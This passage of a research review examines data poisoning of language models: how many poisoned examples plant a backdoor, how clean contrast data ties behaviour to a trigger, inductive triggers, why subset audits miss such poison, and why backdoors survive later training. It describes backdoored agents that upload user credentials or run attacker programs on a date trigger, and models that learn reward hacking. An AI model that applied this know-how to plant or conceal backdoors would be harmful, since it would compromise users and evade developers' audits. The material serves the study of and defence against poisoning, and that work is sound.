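If g stays constant, the total movement over many batches is −ηKg/B, where K is the total number of poisoned examples, regardless of how they are divided among batches. In practice, g changes as the model learns. The examples in a batch all correct the same version of the model, so many of the corrections are redundant, whereas an example in a later batch corrects what the model still gets wrong. AdamW also rescales each update, so five times as much poison in a batch may not move the parameters five times as far. Both explanations fit the result, but Souly and colleagues did not test them.

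An extreme version of the experiment used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. The German backdoor had a high attack success rate after four such batches. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, compared with the few hundred that produced gibberish when scattered through pretraining. The behaviors and training conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed and the number of training steps containing them both vary. In the runs from scratch, the poisoned documents were so sparse that most of them probably fell in separate batches, so the number of examples and the number of steps would have been nearly equal.

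The same experiment compared three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean pretraining. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, so a fourfold difference in clean pretraining had no clear effect on how quickly the model learned it.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data more widely, from about 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack success rate across this range.

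The additional clean examples were ordinary harmless instructions. For each poisoned example, the data also always included one contrast example, in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The result therefore shows that adding unrelated data did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned examples, but it leaves open what would happen if contrast examples greatly outnumbered them.

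GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model that the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, gave a similar result for the German backdoor. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Each setting had one to three runs, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences between the datasets.

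Souly and colleagues also searched for a simple equation to fit these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they obtained

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the predicted success rate is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent, which pushes the success rate towards 100%. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% shows that a dataset 100 times larger, with 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, needs only about 17% more poisoned examples. The form of the equation depends on which mathematical operations the search allowed, so it describes these experiments and is a poor basis for predicting much larger ones.

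The learning rate had a far larger effect. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. The number needed therefore depends on the training setup, even if it changes little with the amount of clean data.

The order of the training data also mattered. In some Llama runs, all the harmless instructions came first and the poisoned and contrast examples came last. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor after about 10,000 harmless instructions than after 1,000. This differs from the Pythia checkpoint test, where earlier clean training had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for it, but suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the parameters to a point from which the backdoor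 is harder to learn.

### Why more clean data may not dilute the poison

The idea of orthogonal updates offers one explanation. Suppose each poisoned step lowers the loss on the planted behavior by a, each clean step raises it by c on average, and the behavior appears once the loss has fallen by L. After k poisoned and T clean steps, the loss has fallen by ka − cT. The number of poisoned steps needed is therefore

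k = (L + cT)/a.

If poisoned and clean updates are orthogonal, c is zero and k does not depend on the amount of clean data. If c is positive and T is very large, k grows almost in proportion to T, so the attacker needs a roughly constant share of the data.

With L = 5 and a = 0.04, for example, the model needs 125 poisoned steps if c is zero. If each clean step undoes 0.0001, the model needs 150 poisoned steps in a run with 10,000 clean steps and 625 in a run with 200,000. Interference small enough to go unnoticed in a short run can therefore greatly increase the number of poisoned steps needed in a long one.

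The formula oversimplifies forgetting by assuming that every clean step does the same damage. Chang and colleagues found that models quickly lose most of what they gain from an exposure, then lose the rest more and more slowly. If poisoned examples follow the same pattern, making the gaps between them 20 times longer causes much less than 20 times as much forgetting. The number of poisoned examples needed could then stay nearly constant even without perfect orthogonality.

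Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models may learn more from each example. In the formula, a would then rise with model size and could offset the additional clean data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence for this in *Hubble*. They trained language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens, including texts they had inserted a known number of times. The larger model memorized these texts after fewer repetitions.

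When the model stayed the same size, however, more clean data had no visible effect on the number of poisoned examples needed, either in the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter pretraining runs or over a much wider range in the fine-tuning runs. If greater efficiency in large models were the whole explanation, that number should have risen. It therefore seems more likely that the clean data interfered little. Greater efficiency may explain why the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models acquired the backdoor after somewhat fewer documents than the smallest model.

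This conclusion about mechanism is an inference, because Souly and colleagues measured how models behaved and did not report how the gradients of their poisoned examples aligned with those of the clean data. Eichin and colleagues found near-zero alignment for rare ordinary sequences in Pythia models. A made-up trigger should meet even less interference, because clean text contains no evidence about what follows it. But the planted behavior may use parts of the model that clean training changes.

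### Cases where the share matters

Clean data does dilute some kinds of learning. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model memorized them less well from the larger set when they were repeated the same number of times in both. In separate runs, a 1-billion-parameter model did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of its training. The fivefold difference in training set size is similar to the fourfold range in Souly and colleagues' runs at a fixed model size, so the range alone does not explain why the results differ.

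This difference may come from the material being learned. Hundreds of poisoned documents all train the model on one rule, so each reinforces what it learned from the others. An inserted passage is reinforced only by its own copies, and other passages or biographies may interfere with it. Backdoors and memorized passages are also measured differently. Memorization scores can fall gradually, while a backdoor far above its success threshold can weaken and still count as successful. No experiment has compared the two kinds of material in the same model, so how much each reason matters is unknown.

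When a model has many facts to store, diluting them with other text can severely limit how many it learns. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter language model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the biographies' share exceeded about 30%. Gu and colleagues also found similar sudden transitions in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

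Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the average loss most. When the biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, learning them lowers the loss less than improving predictions of web text does. A backdoor is a single rule and should take up far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of facts, so this limit may not apply to it. Gu and colleagues did not test backdoors, but their results show that many exposures do not guarantee learning.

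The share also matters for effects without a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a language model's predictions on clean text grows approximately as a power of the poisoned share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models favored an answer that the poisoned text promoted. In a 65-million-parameter base model, that rate rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens. At a fixed model and dataset size, the number of poisoned tokens rises with the share, so these figures cannot show which of the two caused the change. The shift was gradual, unlike the abrupt appearance of the gibberish backdoor.

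### More complex behaviors

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data, using a more complex behavior than switching language or writing gibberish. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent still did the requested work but added a command that uploaded the user's credentials.

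Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A backdoor counted as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more poisoned examples, success became common, including in datasets where they made up a much smaller share.

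This supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples in a new setting, although the amount of clean data again varied only fourfold. Chance also affected results near the boundary. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Near the boundary, it is therefore more accurate to give a probability that the backdoor takes hold than a fixed number of examples needed to plant it.

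Pallakonda and colleagues needed roughly ten times as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues did to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. The complexity of the behavior may be one reason, but the experiments also differed in the model, the fine-tuning method, the standard for success and the trigger. A date differs from other dates by only a digit or two, so it may be harder to learn as a trigger than a distinctive phrase.

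The 250-document figure did not hold for a harder behavior planted in pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then turned them into agents with clean post-training. The planted behavior was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, agents of all three sizes never ran such a command, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

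These agents had been through post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor directly in base models. A score of zero could therefore mean that the model never learned the behavior or that post-training removed it. With 50,000 poisoned documents, final success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in single runs at the three model sizes. These results are too erratic to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

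Clean data can also help a backdoor form. Clarke and colleagues found that contrast examples strengthened their German backdoor, but the model still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples no matter how much clean data they added.

### How far the result extends

The pretraining result covers models with up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. Developers now use far more text. Pretraining for the Olmo 3 family, for example, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In a dataset of that size, 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up about 0.000007%, less than a twentieth of the smallest share with which Souly and colleagues planted the gibberish backdoor.

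Developers also often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In the experiments from scratch, the highest ratio was about 40, and only the two smaller models reached it. Training a model of the same size for longer gives updates from clean data more chances to overwrite a backdoor, but it doesn't make the model better at learning from each poisoned example. Interference too weak to detect over 260 billion tokens could therefore raise the number of poisoned examples needed when training lasts for several trillion. Anthropic accordingly says it is unclear whether the pattern will continue in larger models.

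## Why the behavior attaches to the trigger

A poisoned example contains a task, a subject and a format as well as the trigger and the unwanted behavior. If these are the same in every poisoned example, several rules fit the data equally well. A model could learn to misbehave when the trigger is present, on that kind of task, or all the time. It has a backdoor only if it learns the rule about the trigger, and the poisoned examples alone cannot determine which rule it should learn.

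### Behavior that spreads beyond the trigger

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct entirely on poisoned examples, 6,000 conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial advice. They trained a separate model for each of four triggers. Every conversation began with that model's trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to finance. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

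| Trigger | With the trigger | Without it | Without it, when training preserved default answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random code | 61% | 49% | 5% |
| A number | 57% | 49% | 3% |
| A date | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| An unusual persona | 67% | 28% | 2% |

The models had learned to give harmful advice, but they gave it almost as often without the code or the number as with it. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the answers the model gives without a system prompt. This cut the false trigger rate to between 2% and 5%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 60% or above. In similar experiments with other habits, mixing in the original model's own answers, which are in effect clean examples without the trigger, worked about as well.

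The behavior trained with the persona leaked least, probably because a persona changes the model's state more than an arbitrary number does. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on 120 fine-tuned models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The further a system prompt moved the model's activations from their default before fine-tuning, the more closely the trained behavior stayed tied to that prompt (the average correlation was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other). They also trained a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt, and then trained it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. It cheated about equally often under other prompts. Without the first step, the difference in cheating rates had been 18.5 percentage points.

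Psychologists have long studied the same problem in animals. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates overshadowing with a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The squirrel learns to follow the smell, which it perceives more easily, and fails to recognize the tree in other seasons. In the standard Rescorla–Wagner model, all the cues present share one prediction error. The more noticeable cue gains strength faster, and once the cues together predict the fruit, no error remains to strengthen the other cue.

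Image classifiers have a similar bias. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks that classified photographs of birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, apparently because the background was easier to detect than the bird. If a trigger is a single name in a long prompt, the task may be easier to detect than the name, and the model may then attach the behavior almost entirely to the task.

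### German answers from lists of numbers

The lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German are such a case. Clarke and colleagues' main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned lists, with the name Michael as the trigger. The prompts of the contrast examples had other names or no name. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from the output of a closely related model even though the trait isn't visible in that output.

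After ten passes over the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 contrast examples added, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues also tried two names from the clean data, two names absent from training, and prompts with no name. The model answered all of these prompts in English.

Adding data also adds training steps, so the clean lists might have helped only by prolonging training. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the German rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4%, and German answers were about as common for names absent from the training data as for Michael. When they removed the names from all the examples, the rate was 0% in all nine settings, including some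 where it had exceeded 90% with the names.

They then held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share of poisoned ones. The German rate was 0% with no poison, rose to a peak of 58.7% when poisoned lists made up 30% of the data, and fell to 0% when they made up all of it. The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs it was at 35%, and the rate at 30% was 36.7%. Teachers that answered in Spanish or French produced the same rise and fall at lower rates.

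Gemma-3-4b-it, a model from another developer, behaved similarly when trained on 15,000 poisoned lists. Its German rate rose from 0% without clean data to 98.7% with the largest amount. But with about 50,000 poisoned lists, it began to learn the backdoor from those lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. Contrast examples are therefore not always necessary, but they reduced the number of poisoned lists Gemma needed from about 50,000 to a few thousand.

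### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

The effect might have been specific to subliminal learning, which is an unusual way to acquire a behavior. Clarke and colleagues therefore repeated the test with poisoned answers that people could recognize as odd.

The first of these tests builds on a finding by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were the 19th century. When asked how many states the US has, for example, it answered 38. A rule that applied only to questions about birds would have fitted the training data just as well. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broader rule is simpler for a pretrained model, because its training data included many 19th-century authors and presumably none who wrote as if it were the 19th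 century only when discussing birds. They did not test this explanation.

Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael in front of 600 requests answered with outdated bird names. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to about 8% of general questions from Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, which used other users' names and current bird names, the rate was 71.9%, and for Gemma it was 77.3%. Longer training alone does not explain this, because Gemma reached only 7.7% in runs of equal length with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600. The percentages are probably too high because the AI judge that assigned them was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. The rest contained fragments of one, but these also appeared only for Michael.

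The next test used a harmful trait, reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring rule without doing what the task is for. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking with a system prompt that instructed the model to do it. Developers use such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model will associate the behavior with the instruction and not show it when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every run used 970 examples and the same number of steps.

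Clarke and colleagues then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful or hostile answers. Under the inoculation prompt, the original model gave such answers 4.3% of the time, and the model trained only on poisoned examples gave them 6.7% of the time. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the data, the rate was 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. The increase is much smaller than in the German experiment, and each figure comes from the training pass with the highest rate, which inflates it slightly. A system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt also produced some harmful answers.

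The clearest evidence of how credit moves comes from a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a network that could already classify handwritten digits. Their data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, and correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then added 9,000 clean, unpatched images of 0 to 4.

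| Test images labeled as 7 | Without the clean 0–4 images | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Digits 0 to 4 without the patch | 83.5% | almost none |

Without the clean images, the network mostly learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 as sevens, with or without a patch. The clean images ruled that out, so the network learned to associate the patch with sevens, and the patch then affected digits that had never carried it in training. Because the number of steps was fixed, the network also saw each poisoned image less often when clean images were added, about 8 times instead of 38. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead left the rate for patched digits at 6.2%.

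### Which clean examples provide a contrast

Clean data strengthened the backdoor most when it matched the poisoned data in task and format. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. When they replaced half of the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the bird experiment, the best contrast was the modern name of the same species, and general instructions had no effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised the rate of harmful answers slightly, from 6.7% to 9.7%, but math problems did not.

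Unrelated clean data has a clearer effect when the model would otherwise misbehave with or without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of risky financial advice that Zhao and colleagues used. After training on 1,500 examples without a trigger or clean data, the model gave harmful answers to 19% to 25% of general questions. In other runs, they added an arbitrary tag to 6,000 examples and mixed in 30,000 general instructions without the tag as clean data. The model then gave harmful answers to about 40% of prompts with the tag and at most 3.6% of those without it. The clean data confined a behavior that the risky advice could teach by itself. This differs from the number-list experiment, where the behavior did not appear without clean data.

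A behavior can attach to a trigger that no one designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that all had the same form, but only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The models gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a user bored on a road trip. The subject of fish distinguished the harmful recipes from the harmless ones, and it became the trigger.

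Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, the overall rate of harmful answers rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell by more than the variation between training runs. The pattern on those questions resembles the rise and fall in Clarke and colleagues' results, but Dubiński and colleagues have no explanation for it.

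Clean answers, which lack the unwanted trait, have a different effect when they appear with the trigger than when they appear without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses in six experiments on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most training examples showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as answering in French and writing in capitals, under a prompt that requested the unwanted trait. Another 5% were clean. The researchers repeated the clean examples until they filled a quarter of the training positions, and placed them under varied prompts that did not request the unwanted trait. In every experiment, the models then showed the unwanted trait much less often under other prompts, but still showed it on request.

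Replacing some of the unwanted answers under the requesting prompt with clean ones weakened the unwanted trait under that prompt too, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, up to the 50% tested. Clean answers without the trigger can therefore teach a model to limit a behavior to that trigger, but adding them where the trigger is present weakens the link. The prompts in these experiments explicitly asked for the behavior, and a model can partly follow such requests without this training. The effect of an arbitrary trigger would depend entirely on the learned link and might weaken at a different rate.

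### A minimum number of poisoned examples

Contrast examples cannot replace poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists before it answered Michael in German at all:

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

This is in the same range as the few hundred examples that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Clarke and colleagues found that theirs depends on batch size. In runs with 500 poisoned lists, the model learned nothing with batches of 16, 32 or 64, even though these runs took more training steps. With batches of 128, one run in three reached 30% and the others stayed at 0%. With batches of 256, two of the three runs reached 24%. At this mixture, a batch of about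 201 contains one poisoned list on average, so the backdoor seems to appear around the batch size at which most batches contain at least one.

Adding clean data at a fixed batch size of 128 showed the same limit. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, a batch held 2.5 poisoned lists on average, and the highest German rates in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, the average fell to 0.32 and the highest rates to 0% and 2%. Too much contrast had begun to weaken the backdoor. But the backdoor does not always need an average of one poisoned list per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when a batch held fewer than half a poisoned list on average.

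Poisoning also worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, where the poisoned documents mostly arrived in separate batches. Those documents contained the planted gibberish itself, whereas the number lists contain only a faint statistical trace of German. A faint signal may need several examples close together to stand out from the noise of the other updates. This explanation would fit both results, but no experiment has tested it.

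### A regression model of how credit is divided

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple statistical model of why contrast helps. Suppose that the strength of the trait in a response is the sum of two contributions, b_task when the prompt contains the number task and b_trig when it contains the name. The poisoned examples contain both, and show the trait at strength θ. The clean examples contain only the task, and do not show the trait. Training also tends to keep a model close to where it started, which the regression represents by penalizing large contributions (this is ridge regression). Leaving out random noise, the fitted model minimizes

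n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig².

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned one. The constants a and c are the strengths of the penalty on attributing the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task affects the whole prompt and response, so a small change in the parameters that respond to it is enough to change the output. The trigger is only a single name, so changing the output through it takes a larger parameter change.

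At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both contributions are zero, which gives

c b_trig = (a + q n_c) b_task.

Without clean data, the trigger receives only a/c times as much credit as the task. Each well-matched clean example raises the resistance on the task side, so credit moves to the trigger. Solving for the fraction L of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger gives

L = b_trig/θ = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

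With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with perfectly matched clean data (q = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples give the following results:

| Clean examples | c/n_p | c/(a + q n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

The last value is close to the measured 72% only by coincidence, because L is not a percentage of German answers. The regression assumes only that the German rate rises with L, but it reproduces the pattern of the results. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03. No amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500, so a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed.

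For a dataset of fixed size, L is highest when the poisoned share is about √q/(1 + √q), which is never more than one half. A peak at 30% would mean that q is about 0.18. That value seems low for number lists that differ mainly in the user's name. Clarke and colleagues have no separate measurement of q.

One experiment tested whether the predicted division of credit appears inside the network. For each prompt, it compared a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's and measured how far they had moved in the direction produced by an instruction to answer in German. If training attaches the behavior to the task, the activations should move slightly in that direction on every prompt. In the model trained only on poisoned lists, they moved by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names. In the model trained on the mixture, they moved by 600 units for Michael, while the shift for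 other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. This supports the explanation, although the model trained on poison alone already responded somewhat more to Michael than to other names, and the comparison covers only one model of each kind.

### What the regression leaves unexplained

The regression predicts that no number of poisoned examples alone will produce more than a trace of the backdoor, but Gemma learned it from 50,000. Both Gemma and Qwen also learned it from 30,000 poisoned lists without clean data when the German-speaking model had answered prompts that lacked the name and the researchers added the name afterwards. The formula has no term for whether the name was in the prompt when the German-speaking model answered it.

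In another experiment, the lists came from a model that Clarke and colleagues had trained to be harmful towards Michael. The student gave harmful answers to Michael 70% of the time with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% of the time with 150,000 of each. Under the illustrative constants, L would instead have risen from 0.75 to 0.98, since more data of both kinds should always help.

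The formula leaves out batches, so it cannot explain why a backdoor fades when poisoned examples become too sparse. It also leaves out the optimizer, which mattered a great deal. With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German. In the bird experiment, Qwen trained with plain gradient descent gave 19th-century answers about equally often to Michael (8.8%) and to others (10.1%), so it learned some of the trait but did not tie it to the name. AdamW's rescaling of gradients could amplify the rare updates that involve the name, but Clarke and colleagues did not test this. They note that the runs with plain gradient descent may simply have trained too little.

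Most of the language-model runs also changed only a small set of added parameters, using a method called LoRA. When all of Gemma's parameters were fine-tuned, the model learned the backdoor in all nine runs but later lost it completely in six, while training on the same data. The two sets of runs used different learning rates, so the reason for the loss is unclear.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

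In all these experiments, the poisoned examples contain the trigger and the model has to pick it out. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can also infer a trigger that is absent from its fine-tuning data, which they call an inductive backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on goals that match those of the good Terminator, the robot that protects people in the later films. The fine-tuning data did not mention 1984, the year in which the first film is set. In that film, the same actor plays a robot sent to kill. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, the fine-tuned model sometimes adopted the killer's goals.

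The model must have drawn on what it learned about the films in pretraining. This makes the result seem less strange, but it was still hard to predict. One of the researchers pointed out in a discussion of the work that a later film has the good robot protecting the heroine in 1984 too, and that its story was in the training data. A model could reasonably have extended the good behavior to that year.

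Betley and colleagues ran a second experiment that shows how such a rule develops during training. Each trigger was a string of digits with a number in a fixed position, and the behavior was to act like the US president with that number. For example, "57201609" was the trigger for acting like the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. They left some presidents and their triggers out of the training data and tested whether the model could still match them.

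Some training runs found the rule and others did not, although they differed only in their random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the unseen presidents was at first 0.83, the level of guessing on this test, and then jumped to 1 during the second pass over the data. The training loss fell smoothly, and about equally, in the successful and unsuccessful runs. Betley and colleagues grouped the runs by final accuracy, which explains why one group ended higher, but not why its accuracy rose so abruptly or why the loss did not reflect the jump.

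### What an audit of part of the data can miss

Developers often check a dataset by examining its parts separately. They might inspect each source, or fine-tune a small model on a suspicious subset and test what it learns. In that test, a model trained on the 5,000 number lists would have produced no German, and one trained on the reward-hacking examples would have given harmful answers barely more often than the original model. The clean examples would also have passed, because there is nothing wrong with them.

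The poisoned and clean examples produce the backdoor in combination, so its effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In the regression, the poisoned examples alone have an effect of 0.03, the clean examples alone have none, and the two together have an effect of 0.76. The harm one poisoned list does therefore depends on the data that accompanies it.

The loss trajectory of a single example has the same weakness. If the loss on a poisoned list falls, the model is getting better at predicting that list, but it could be relying on the task, the name or both. In the runs with unseen presidents, a large model learned different rules despite nearly identical training losses. A loss trajectory might still show that an example is unusual, but it cannot by itself establish what the model will do on new prompts.

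Audits of subsets can still be useful. They would have caught the financial advice, which is plainly harmful and changes a model's behavior without any clean data. A test on Gemma would also have exposed the number lists, if there were enough of them. The evidence for the stronger effect, where poison has almost no effect until clean data activates it, comes from an image classifier and from fine-tuning two language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues did not test it in pretraining, where the clean data is far more varied and much of it would not match the poison closely.

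A developer could test a suspicious subset together with clean examples of the same task, so that examples containing a trigger can be compared with examples that lack it. The developer would have to find those clean examples without knowing what the trigger is. Clarke and colleagues suggest instead removing or standardizing features that identify each example's source, such as templates and model tags, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tried this, and it would not remove a trigger that is part of the content, such as fish in a recipe.

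## Why later clean training weakens some backdoors and spares others

Developers often keep training a model that contains a backdoor, because they don't know it is there or they built on a model someone else released. The later data rarely include the trigger, so few examples, if any, correct the planted behavior. Even so, the attack success rate often falls. In some experiments it drops from 100% to below 10%, while in others it barely changes.

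### How clean updates reach the backdoor

Clean training can change a behavior that it never elicits because both depend on the same parameters. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, apply the formula for the effect of one small step to the backdoor's own loss. This loss, L, is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the planted response when the trigger is present. After one clean update it becomes approximately

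L′ ≈ L − η G_b · G_c,

where G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, G_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data and η is again the learning rate. A negative inner product means that the clean update weakens the backdoor. A positive one means that it strengthens the backdoor, even though no clean example contains the trigger.

Whether a backdoor survives should therefore depend on how low its loss is when clean training starts and on whether clean updates raise or lower that loss. Zhan and colleagues measure the first with backdoor strength, defined as −ln L, where L is the backdoor's loss, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. They measure the second with gradient compatibility, defined as G_b · G_c divided by the length of G_b, where G_b and G_c are the gradients on the backdoor and clean data. This equals the alignment of the two gradients multiplied by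 the length of G_c, so it depends on the size of the clean gradient as well as its direction.

Backdoors that all score 100% on a test can differ greatly in strength. If the model gives the planted response a probability p close to 1, the loss is about 1 − p, so a strength of 10 means the model has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing anything else, and a strength of 14 means about 1 in 1.2 million. A test with a few hundred prompts could not distinguish these two strengths.

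A simplified calculation shows why the difference matters later. For a strong backdoor, strength is almost equal to the log odds of the planted response, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that each clean step lowers the log odds by 0.004, which adds up to 12 over 3,000 steps:

| Strength at the start | Log odds after 3,000 clean steps | Probability of the planted response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 12% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
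| 14 | 2 | 88% |

The same clean training nearly removes one backdoor and leaves another mostly intact, although all three looked equally reliable at the start.

### Testing strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored coding agent, gave them all the same clean supervised fine-tuning, and compared groups of variants in which either strength or compatibility varied while the other stayed nearly constant. When compatibility was close to zero, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. In two other groups, where strength was nearly constant, the success rate usually but not always rose with compatibility.

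The comparison supports both parts of the account, but the two properties depend on the same parameters and the experimenters could separate them only approximately. They also ran it on an earlier split of the data, in which some examples used to prepare the variants reappeared in the clean fine-tuning. Ordinary backdoors survived better on that split than on the stricter one Zhan and colleagues used for their main results. In the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, the success rate after fine-tuning was 40% instead of 20%. The range from 23% to 95% is therefore more useful as evidence that strength matters than as an estimate of how many backdoors survive in practice.

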